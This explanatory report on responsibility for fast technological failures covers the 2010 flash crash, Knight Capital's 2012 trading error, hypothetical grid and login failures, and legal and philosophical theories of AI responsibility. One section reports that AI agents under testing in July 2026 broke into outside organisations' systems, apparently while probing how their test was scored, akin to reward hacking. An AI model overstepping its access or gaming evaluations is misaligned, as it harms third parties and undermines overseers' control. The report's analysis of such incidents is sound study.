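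### Ordinary behaviour by high-frequency traders

Before the official report appeared, many people blamed high-frequency traders for the crash. In a 2014 revision of *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) concluded that these traders did not cause it but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. For the published version, they used records of E-mini transactions by more than 15,000 accounts over four days and classed 16 of the most active accounts as high-frequency traders. During the crash, these accounts bought and sold in response to price changes in the same statistical pattern as on the three days before.

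The sixteen firms also kept to their usual limits. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not absorb a sale of 75,000. No firm in the E-mini market is obliged to keep buying when others sell. Even if one of the sixteen had been more patient that afternoon, the sale would still have overwhelmed the rest. This explanation is structural, because the market had come to depend on firms that were behaving normally and had never promised to support it.

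Aldrich and colleagues accept the official account of a large, badly executed sale, but also describe a market so close to a critical point that any one of millions of actions might have started the fall. This closely resembles Zwetsloot and Dafoe's avalanche. In Aldrich and colleagues' simulation, the chance of another flash crash depends on the ratio of fast traders who use up the available orders to slower investors who trade on what companies are worth. No single firm controls that ratio, so the case also fits Critch and Russell's "diffusion of responsibility".

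The official report and the research on high-frequency traders are not independent evidence. The report's account of E-mini trading relied partly on an early version of the paper, and all four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors. Aldrich and colleagues mention no such connection and used different data, so their agreement with the report is more informative.

### New trading halts

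Regulators acted before they knew which explanation was right. On 10 June 2010, more than three months before the official report and almost five years before Sarao's arrest, the SEC approved a trial rule for shares in the S&P 500. If the price of a share changed by 10% within five minutes, every US market had to stop trading it for five minutes. In September the SEC extended the trial to about a thousand large companies and some funds, and introduced clearer rules on which trades the exchanges would cancel.

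This kind of halt is useful whether the cause is a clumsy sale, a fraud or a shortage of buyers, because it gives people time to find out which. It also applies to all the markets at once, whereas the exchanges' halts during the crash were separate. If regulators had treated the crash only as misuse, they could have banned Sarao and left the market just as vulnerable to the next large sale.

The trial rule applied only to individual shares, so it did not cover the E-mini, a futures contract, which in any case fell by only about half of the 10% needed to trigger a halt. According to the staff report, the five-second pause in Chicago stopped that fall. Aldrich and colleagues are less sure. They found that reports of some trades were reaching the market up to 90 seconds late, and that prices began to recover just after these reports started to be labelled as delayed. Perhaps firms had stopped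 buying because they did not trust the prices they saw. Aldrich and colleagues call this finding preliminary, and according to the staff report, data delays were not the main cause.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital's failure began in 2005, when the firm rearranged part of the program that sent its customers' orders to the stock exchanges. This broke a function that nobody was supposed to use, but Knight left it in place. In late July 2012 the firm incorrectly installed new code in the same program, and on 1 August some customer orders activated the old function. The program could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more orders.

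The SEC (2013) found that in the first 45 minutes of trading, Knight Capital's program sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212. Knight traded over 397 million shares and lost more than $460 million. The losses brought the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). By the time the SEC announced its penalty in October 2013, Knight had become part of KCG Holdings (City A.M., *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake*, 2013).

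Knight Capital's penalty was 12 million dollars, about 2.6% of what the error had already cost. Knight also accepted a censure and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls, but it neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings. The SEC penalised it for inadequate risk controls, not for writing bad code. A rule adopted in 2010 requires brokers with market access to have controls "reasonably designed" to limit the risks, in the words of the SEC's order as quoted in NYU's case record, *Knight Capital Americas LLC*. This was the first time the SEC had enforced the rule.

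Knight's conduct was poor by that rule. It had no control that compared the orders leaving the program with the orders customers had placed, which would probably have caught the fault almost immediately. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error in the program, but nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, which partly excuses the staff who received them but hardly excuses the firm.

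Knight's case is an accident by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition, and also by the counterfactual test, since more care by Knight would have prevented nearly all of the harm. Krueger's worry that the word "accident" excuses people does not apply here, because the SEC fined the firm even though its officials spoke of an "incident" and "missteps", which sound milder than "accident".

Responsibility was easy to assign because one firm, Knight, had written the faulty code, installed it, received the warnings and borne most of the loss. The SEC could compare Knight's controls with the ones the rule required, without dividing the blame among dozens of companies or proving what anyone had intended. After the flash crash, by contrast, investigators had to work out what would have happened if one participant among thousands had acted differently, and Aldrich and colleagues doubt that anyone can do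 this with confidence.

### How far two financial cases can be generalised

Fast failures are unusually easy to investigate in stock markets because exchanges record orders to the millisecond. Exchanges can also cancel trades afterwards, whereas a death from cold during a blackout is irreversible. Yet researchers and prosecutors still disagreed about the flash crash six years later, partly because, according to Aldrich and colleagues, analysts could not see the instructions in the trading programs or rerun the day's trading. Investigators of failures in hospitals or power stations, where records are worse, should expect to disagree for at least as long.

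Two well-known cases can't show how common such failures are. They may also make responsibility look easier to establish than it would be with machine learning. The fund company's program and Knight's followed rules that people had written. Knight could have found its broken function by reading its code, but the developer in the shared-model case couldn't have found the labelling error that way, because the error was in the data.

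### AI agents that broke into other organisations in 2026

Failures are no easier to classify when AI systems do pursue objectives. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests. OpenAI called its August report on the first event an "incident" report, a term that doesn't specify the cause. Anadolu Agency (July 2026) described Anthropic's tests as misconfigured, which attributes the error to the people who set them up.

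In its August 2026 investigation, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, judged that OpenAI's agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked. This is close to what researchers call reward hacking, in which a system pursues a high score by means its designers did not intend. OpenAI did not identify its agents as the likely attackers until a week after the attack ended, which is one reason to call the attack a loss of control.

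All of these descriptions could be true of one event, as with the flash crash. But "misconfiguration" explains much less here than at Knight, because an agent pursuing a score may find a way around the correction. At Knight, correcting the installation would have ended the problem.

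## What does each label imply for responsibility?

Navinder Sarao paid a penalty for placing fake orders after the flash crash, and Knight Capital paid a fine for inadequate risk controls after its own trading failure. Neither penalty depended on whether anyone called the event an accident. But a label can influence whom the public and investigators look at first. People who argue about labels also often mean different things by "responsible".

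### Four meanings of "responsible"

A person or thing is causally responsible for an outcome if it helped bring it about. In the grid case, the weather front and the protective equipment that disconnected the lines were both causally responsible for the blackout. A duty of role, such as the engineers' duty to watch the grid, comes with a job or position and exists before anything goes wrong. Moral blame is a judgement that somebody acted badly, and most accounts require that the person had enough knowledge and control to have acted better. Legal liability means that a court or agency can punish somebody or make them pay.

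People and organizations often bear one kind of responsibility without another. An insurer may be liable for deaths it did nothing to cause. An engineer who falls asleep on a quiet night neglects a duty and deserves some blame, even if no harm follows.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which summarizes the survey of 272 experts on AI risk, combines several of these ideas. It defines responsibility as an actor's obligation to address a risk, its capability to do so and its causal influence on the harm. The experts considered developers of general-purpose AI and governance actors, such as governments and regulators, the most responsible by this definition, and users and the public the most vulnerable. One expert thought "upstream" actors should carry most of the burden because they are the best place to intervene. That is a good reason to give them duties, but it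 doesn't show they have done anything wrong. MIT calls the mismatch between who is vulnerable and who is responsible a "responsibility gap", a phrase philosophers use for a different problem.

### Can harm leave nobody to blame?

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the way people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. The operator is responsible for what a machine does if it works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle exploded, its manufacturer is. The operator's responsibility rests on control, which he has because the manufacturer's instructions let him predict what the machine will do.

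Matthias argues that the rule fails for machines that change their own rules while in use. In one example, an elevator that keeps learning from the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, so Matthias thinks nobody can justly hold the manufacturer responsible. If nobody had enough control over what such a machine did, there is a responsibility gap. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow extended the worry to autonomous weapons. He considered the gap serious enough to justify banning them, according to Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*.

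The test cases provide little evidence of such a gap. The forecaster, the dispatch program and the login classifier do not change their own rules while in use. Matthias also relies on the fact that nobody can see what a neural network has learned by looking inside it. Even if that is true of the classifier, its developer would have found the fault by checking it against a small set of correctly labelled requests. A trading program that its firm retrains every night is more like the elevator, though people at the firm still chose its loss limit.

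Another of Matthias's examples resembles the login case. A program looks for cancer cells in microscope images, and its designers have accepted more false alarms to miss fewer cancers. Matthias thinks nobody can justly blame the programmer for a false alarm if everyone knew the program's limits beforehand. The login developer also had to balance two kinds of error, but never decided to turn nearly everyone away. That happened because the labels were wrong, which is an ordinary kind of carelessness.

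Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, describes moral responsibility as a flexible process that can accommodate new technology. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises his argument as a dilemma. If people can trace the harm to a responsible human, there is no gap. If they cannot, and a machine is not a suitable target for blame either, the demand for somebody to blame is mistaken.

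The second half of the dilemma is harder to accept, at least for someone whose mother died of cold in the blackout. *Find the Gap* agrees with Tigard that people hold one another responsible all the time without complete knowledge or control, but objects that he doesn't clearly explain what justifies this. It suggests that part of the justification is that holding people responsible makes them more responsible. On that view, one can reasonably demand an answer from the grid company even if nobody there was clearly at fault, because the demand may make its managers more careful.

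Peter Königs takes a middle position. According to Champagne, he accepts that responsibility gaps may arise, but only where nobody was careless or malicious, and he thinks such cases need not worry us much. Champagne replies that a gap that troubles nobody makes as little sense as a calamity that troubles nobody. Champagne is right if "gap" means that somebody ought to be responsible and nobody is. But if it means only that nobody is responsible, a lightning strike leaves a gap too, and few people consider that a moral problem.

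Champagne also holds that only strict autonomy, resembling free will, creates responsibility gaps, and that nobody has yet built a robot that can make its own decisions. By that standard, no program in the test cases creates a responsibility gap. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, reach a similar result without such a strict notion of autonomy. They think that some harms are blameless and that blame for the rest is indirect and belongs to designers, manufacturers or regulators. For them, the main question is whether people build machines whose level of risk is morally acceptable. That question suits fast disasters because people have made nearly all the important decisions before the first alarm.

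Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI leaves too many people responsible rather than too few. By responsibility he means answerability, the duty to explain oneself to the people one has harmed. A person is answerable if they caused a harm and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. Kiener adapts Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver would disrespect the parents if he told them that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care.

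In the grid case, the forecasting firm, the supplier of the dispatch program and the grid company all arguably meet Kiener's two conditions, so the bereaved families could demand an answer from each. The practical danger is that each company gives an accurate explanation that traces the failure to someone else's part of the system.

### Many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the same danger in government as "the problem of many hands". He argued that so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to identify who is morally responsible for the result. He rejected two easy solutions, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming everyone equally, and proposed judging individuals by what they contributed and what they could have known.

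Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. One of her examples, according to *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in at least six accidents in the 1980s. So many programmers and executives had worked on it that the responsibility of key individuals was hard to see. She listed three other barriers to accountability: people accept bugs as normal, they blame the computer, and companies own software without accepting liability for it.

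Philosophers sometimes use "responsibility gap" for two different problems. The gap Matthias described arises because nobody can predict what a machine will do, and it could occur with a single machine and a single owner. The problem of many hands arises because many people contribute to an outcome, whether or not a machine is involved. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) treats the concept as defective and proposes splitting it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Some such division is useful, because better records could help identify who was at fault but wouldn't help if nobody had control.

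The market case is mainly a problem of many hands. Each firm could predict its own program fairly well and contributed a little to the fall in prices. Better records would show exactly who sold what and when, but not that any sale was wrong.

### The nearest operator

When responsibility is hard to divide, people tend to assign it to whoever was closest to the controls. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human operator had only limited control over the technology but absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

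After the accident at Three Mile Island, newspaper headlines blamed human error. The operators had made things worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the tank holding the reactor core, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe and had not shut the reactor down. The presidential commission described these wider problems, but it also wrote that "except for human failures" the major accident would have been a minor incident.

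Elish's second example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots misunderstood what was happening. American headlines focused on the pilots' mistakes. Airbus already knew about the problem and had begun replacing the tubes, but not on this aircraft. Under the American certification rules that Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the pilot then fails, only the pilot can have malfunctioned. Yet decades of research show that people are bad at suddenly taking over from a machine they have only been watching.

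The engineers in the grid case are in much the same position. They could be blamed for not taking over by hand, but they had only five minutes to do it, and their employer had given them no warning about the forecast and no reserve. Blaming them would protect the company that set the system up this way.

Elish acknowledges that operators do not always get the blame. In the Therac-25 accidents, the technicians could not have known the machine was malfunctioning, and months of inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault by the time the press reported the overdoses. The login failure resembles these accidents, since local technicians could not see inside the update and the classifier clearly failed. Crumple zones are more likely where every component worked as designed, because then only a human seems to have failed.

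Some operators do deserve blame, including the Uber operator in Tempe, but the law treated her differently from her employer. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, while she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

### What each label suggests

The five labels direct attention to different people, even when they describe the same event.

| Label | People it draws attention to | Remedies it suggests |
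|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Whoever meant harm, and anyone who gave them access | Punishment, checks on customers, restricted access |
| Accident or mistake | Whoever built, tested or operated the system | Safety engineering, testing, training for staff |
| Misalignment | Whoever set the system's objective and trained it | Better objectives and data, closer oversight of the model |
| Structural failure | Regulators, legislators and industry bodies | Common rules and changed incentives |
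| Loss of control | Whoever was supposed to be able to intervene | Shutdown switches, manual reserves, more time to act |

"Misuse" is misleading when someone did wrong but contributed little to the disaster, as may have been true of Sarao. If investigators of the market case discovered that one of the forty firms had also been faking orders, they might easily stop looking for other causes.

Calling a disaster an "accident" may excuse negligence, as Krueger feared, although Shah thought the word sounded like an accusation when a company's product fails. The word is less likely to excuse negligence if people also say who had a duty to prevent the accident. For example, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that deployers and developers should have the primary responsibility for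 mitigating accidents, as with other technologies. Under that rule, calling the blackout an accident would assign primary responsibility to the grid company and its two suppliers.

"Misalignment" may shift blame to the machine. The word "knowingly" in Google DeepMind's short definition makes it easy to imagine the login classifier as a culprit, and Zvi Mowshowitz read the company's scheme as putting misaligned AI at fault. But a classifier cannot feel shame or compensate victims, so blaming it does not help them. Narayanan and Kapoor's definition makes this error less tempting. They call a system misaligned when it works as people designed or commanded, but the design or command does not match what they intended, so the natural next step is to find out who wrote the specification.

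Some future AI systems may be exceptions. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* reports that Christian List has extended his work on group agents to argue that some AI systems could bear a similar form of moral and legal responsibility. This argument could not plausibly apply to a wind-forecasting system. Even with a more capable system, a court would need assets to take, and those would probably have to come from the people who deployed it.

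Calling a disaster "structural" may leave nobody answerable. If forty firms all followed incentives they had not created, each can say that it had no choice. The label is more useful if people then ask who could have changed the incentives and whether they had a duty to do so. The firms may still bear some responsibility, since a company that lobbied against a common trading halt, for example, helped to build the structure it later used as an excuse.

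"Loss of control" implies that somebody had control and lost it. This directs attention to the people in the control room and away from the managers who connected the forecasts to the power stations years earlier. The term can also suggest that a machine took control from people, which would excuse both the managers and the engineers.

### Making companies bear the cost

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a duty is enough alone. They expect market forces to give companies an adequate reason to prevent accidents in many cases, and they want safety regulation to fill the gaps. They observe that safer self-driving car companies have also tended to succeed commercially. Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, is the leader, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Four companies are weak evidence of a general rule, and one of them, Tesla, still faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny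 whose cost was unknown when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote.

They also explain when the market fails to reward safety. Companies in mining, meatpacking and other industries once competed by neglecting safety because the harm fell on workers and customers. This ends when regulation makes companies pay for the harm they do, for example through liability. But someone first has to attribute the harm to a company. This is fairly easy in transport, where people can usually see which vehicle crashed, and extremely hard for social media, where researchers still dispute whether recommendation algorithms did the damage. Harm from the login failure is easy to attribute in the same way as a vehicle crash, while the market case is more like social media, even though everyone can see that prices fell.

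Narayanan and Kapoor admit one exception, a company so large that it could do catastrophic damage before the market punished it. Their example is a single AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes widespread data loss. They propose preventing such concentration and making society more resilient. For hospitals that depend on one login model, this would mean having alternative suppliers and a manual way to open records.

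### Do courts need to know whether the system had a goal?

Liability mostly takes one of three forms. In a negligence claim, the injured person has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused harm that the law compensates. American judges sometimes express reasonable care by a formula that Judge Learned Hand gave in 1947. A person is negligent if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

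B < P × L

Suppose a reserve power station costs the grid company 2 million dollars a year, and without it there is a 1 in 500 chance each year of a blackout costing 1.5 billion dollars. The expected loss, *P* × *L*, is then 3 million dollars a year, which is more than the reserve costs, so by this formula the company is negligent if it goes without the reserve. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, *P* × *L* would be 1.5 million dollars, and the company would not be negligent. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the forecaster had a goal.

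Product liability depends on whether the product was defective rather than on how careful its maker was. In the United States, a product can be defective because it was not made as designed, its design is unreasonably dangerous, or it lacks adequate warnings. Courts there have disagreed about whether software is a product.

Kiener explains that under strict liability, neither the defendant's state of mind nor evidence of due diligence matters. Common-law courts have long applied it to people who keep dangerous wild animals and, in the United States, to people who use explosives. People can therefore be strictly liable for harm caused by something that has goals, such as a tiger, or something that has none, such as dynamite.

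So none of the three doctrines depends on whether the system had goals. Goals may still matter indirectly. Reasonable care involves stronger precautions for a system that looks for ways around an obstacle than for one that forecasts wind, and a lawyer might argue that nobody could have foreseen a particular strategy that a goal-directed system found. Courts examine the intentions of people, not systems, as when prosecutors have to prove that a defendant in a fraud case meant to deceive.

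In 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because its chatbot had misinformed a passenger about discounted fares for bereaved travelers. The airline had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument without considering what goal, if any, the chatbot was pursuing.

### European law and a proposal for catastrophes

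The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and older products stay under the 1985 rules. Member states must write the directive into national law by that date. They may decide, for example, whether a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, so the outcome of a claim may depend on the country.

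Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges must consider, among other things, the effects of a product's ability to keep learning. The maker of an elevator like Matthias's therefore could not defend itself merely by saying that the elevator had taught itself. However, the directive does not cover a missed meeting as damage. Manufacturers also remain liable for defects caused by updates they control. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely.

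In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. Under certain conditions, judges would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, so victims who sue for negligence still depend on national rules of proof.

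The withdrawn proposal would have relied on the AI Act's definition of an AI system, which mentions "explicit or implicit objectives". This is only loosely a test for goals, though it is about the closest these laws come to one. A small average error counts as an objective under the Act, so the wind forecaster would have qualified. The dispatch program probably would not, since it only carries out rules that people wrote. The difference doesn't matter for product liability, because both are software.

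Ordinary liability also gives developers little financial reason to prevent the part of a very large disaster's harm that exceeds what their assets and insurance could pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed addressing this with strict liability for developers of advanced AI, compulsory insurance, and punitive damages for smaller harms that could have turned into a catastrophe too big to compensate.

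Suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a trillion dollars of harm, which its developer could never pay for. The expected loss is 100 million dollars. Suppose there is also a 1 in 100 chance of a lesser failure that reveals the same danger but doesn't bankrupt the developer. If a court adds 10 billion dollars to the ordinary compensation for that failure, the developer's expected cost rises by 100 million dollars, which equals the expected loss it could otherwise have ignored.

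A court would have to estimate both probabilities, and experts could easily disagree about the first by a factor of a hundred. Weil is concerned with advanced systems, so the proposal probably wouldn't cover a crude wind forecaster. The login classifier isn't advanced either, but it may be a better candidate than it seems, because a failure that lasted an hour may reveal the risk of one that lasts a month. The size of the uncompensated risk is what matters for Weil's purpose, and a model without goals can pose a large one if enough hospitals depend on it.

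### The login failure and the blackout

In the shared-model case the developer is responsible in all four senses. Its update caused the failure, and it had a duty to test what it released to hospitals and emergency call centres. It deserves blame for failing to check its labels independently, at least if such checks were affordable. A patient whose treatment came too late could sue for negligence or, under the new directive, for a defective product. The product claim would be strong because a login system that rejects nearly every genuine user obviously lacks the safety that people expect.

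The hospitals have a smaller share of the responsibility. They had a duty to their patients to keep some manual way of opening records, and a patient might sue them too. The hospitals could not claim their own lost income under the directive, which covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. They would have to rely on their contracts with the developer, which may well limit what the developer owes.

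Responsibility for the blackout is more widely shared, but the grid company is the most likely to be responsible because it chose the forecaster, connected the forecasts to the power stations and could have required a reserve. The forecasting firm would also be responsible if it knew or should have known that its model failed on unusual weather, and so would the supplier that wrote the dispatch rules without a reserve. In many countries, victims could recover full damages from any firm that a court held liable, and the liable firms would then divide the cost among themselves. The three engineers should not be held responsible unless they ignored something that a competent engineer would have seen in five minutes.

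A company can cause harm through its own negligence and still not be legally liable to everyone it harmed. During the New York blackout of 1977, an elderly tenant fell on his apartment building's dark stairs. The courts had found the electricity company, Consolidated Edison, grossly negligent. But in *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), New York's highest court held that the company owed him no duty on those stairs, because his landlord was the customer for the electricity there. The judges wanted to keep liability within manageable limits when millions of people had lost power.

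### Forty causes or none

The ordinary test of causation, whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, fails in the market case. To simplify, suppose that all forty programs sell and that thirty sellers are enough for a collapse. The crash would then have happened even if any one firm had not sold, so under the test none of the forty counts as a cause.

The but-for test identifies the pension fund as a cause, because the crash would not have happened that afternoon without its sale. But the sale was ordinary, and nobody could reasonably have expected the fund to foresee the result. The test therefore identifies the participant that did least wrong, and a court would almost certainly reject the claim because the fund was not negligent.

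Legal theorists have developed a wider test for such cases, under which a contribution is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the harm. Any thirty of the forty sellers would have been enough to cause the harm, but twenty-nine would not, so each seller in a set of thirty is necessary to it. Every firm belongs to some such set, so all forty are causes. That seems closer to the truth than saying no firm was a cause, but it still gives a judge no reason to single out one firm.

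A court could divide the loss in proportion to each firm's sales. *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) is a partial precedent. The plaintiff had developed a tumour after her mother took the drug DES during pregnancy, and the only thing she couldn't prove was which company had made the pills. The Supreme Court of California allowed her to claim from several manufacturers according to their market share. But those manufacturers had all allegedly sold the same dangerous drug. In the market case, the sellers are known, but none of them acted wrongfully, because a reasonable firm sells to limit a loss.

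People who went without wages would find it even harder to get compensation, because courts rarely award negligence damages for purely financial losses and the EU directive doesn't cover such losses. They couldn't easily sue the regulator either, since many countries protect financial regulators from ordinary negligence claims.

The regulator's role still gives it the clearest duty, because only it could have ordered every exchange to halt at once. Whether it also deserves blame depends on what it knew. The case for blame is stronger if its staff had read about the 2010 flash crash, and so had been warned, but still left the smaller exchanges without a halt. The exchanges and the trading firms are answerable in a weaker sense, in that they owe the public an explanation of what their systems did and why they had never tested them together.

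Somebody still has to bear the loss, and Matthias mentions taxes and insurance as ways societies share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. A legislature could charge every trading firm a levy based on how much it trades and compensate victims from the proceeds, without deciding which firm caused the crash. But a firm would pay the same levy however recklessly its program sold, so the regulator would still have to impose the common halt.
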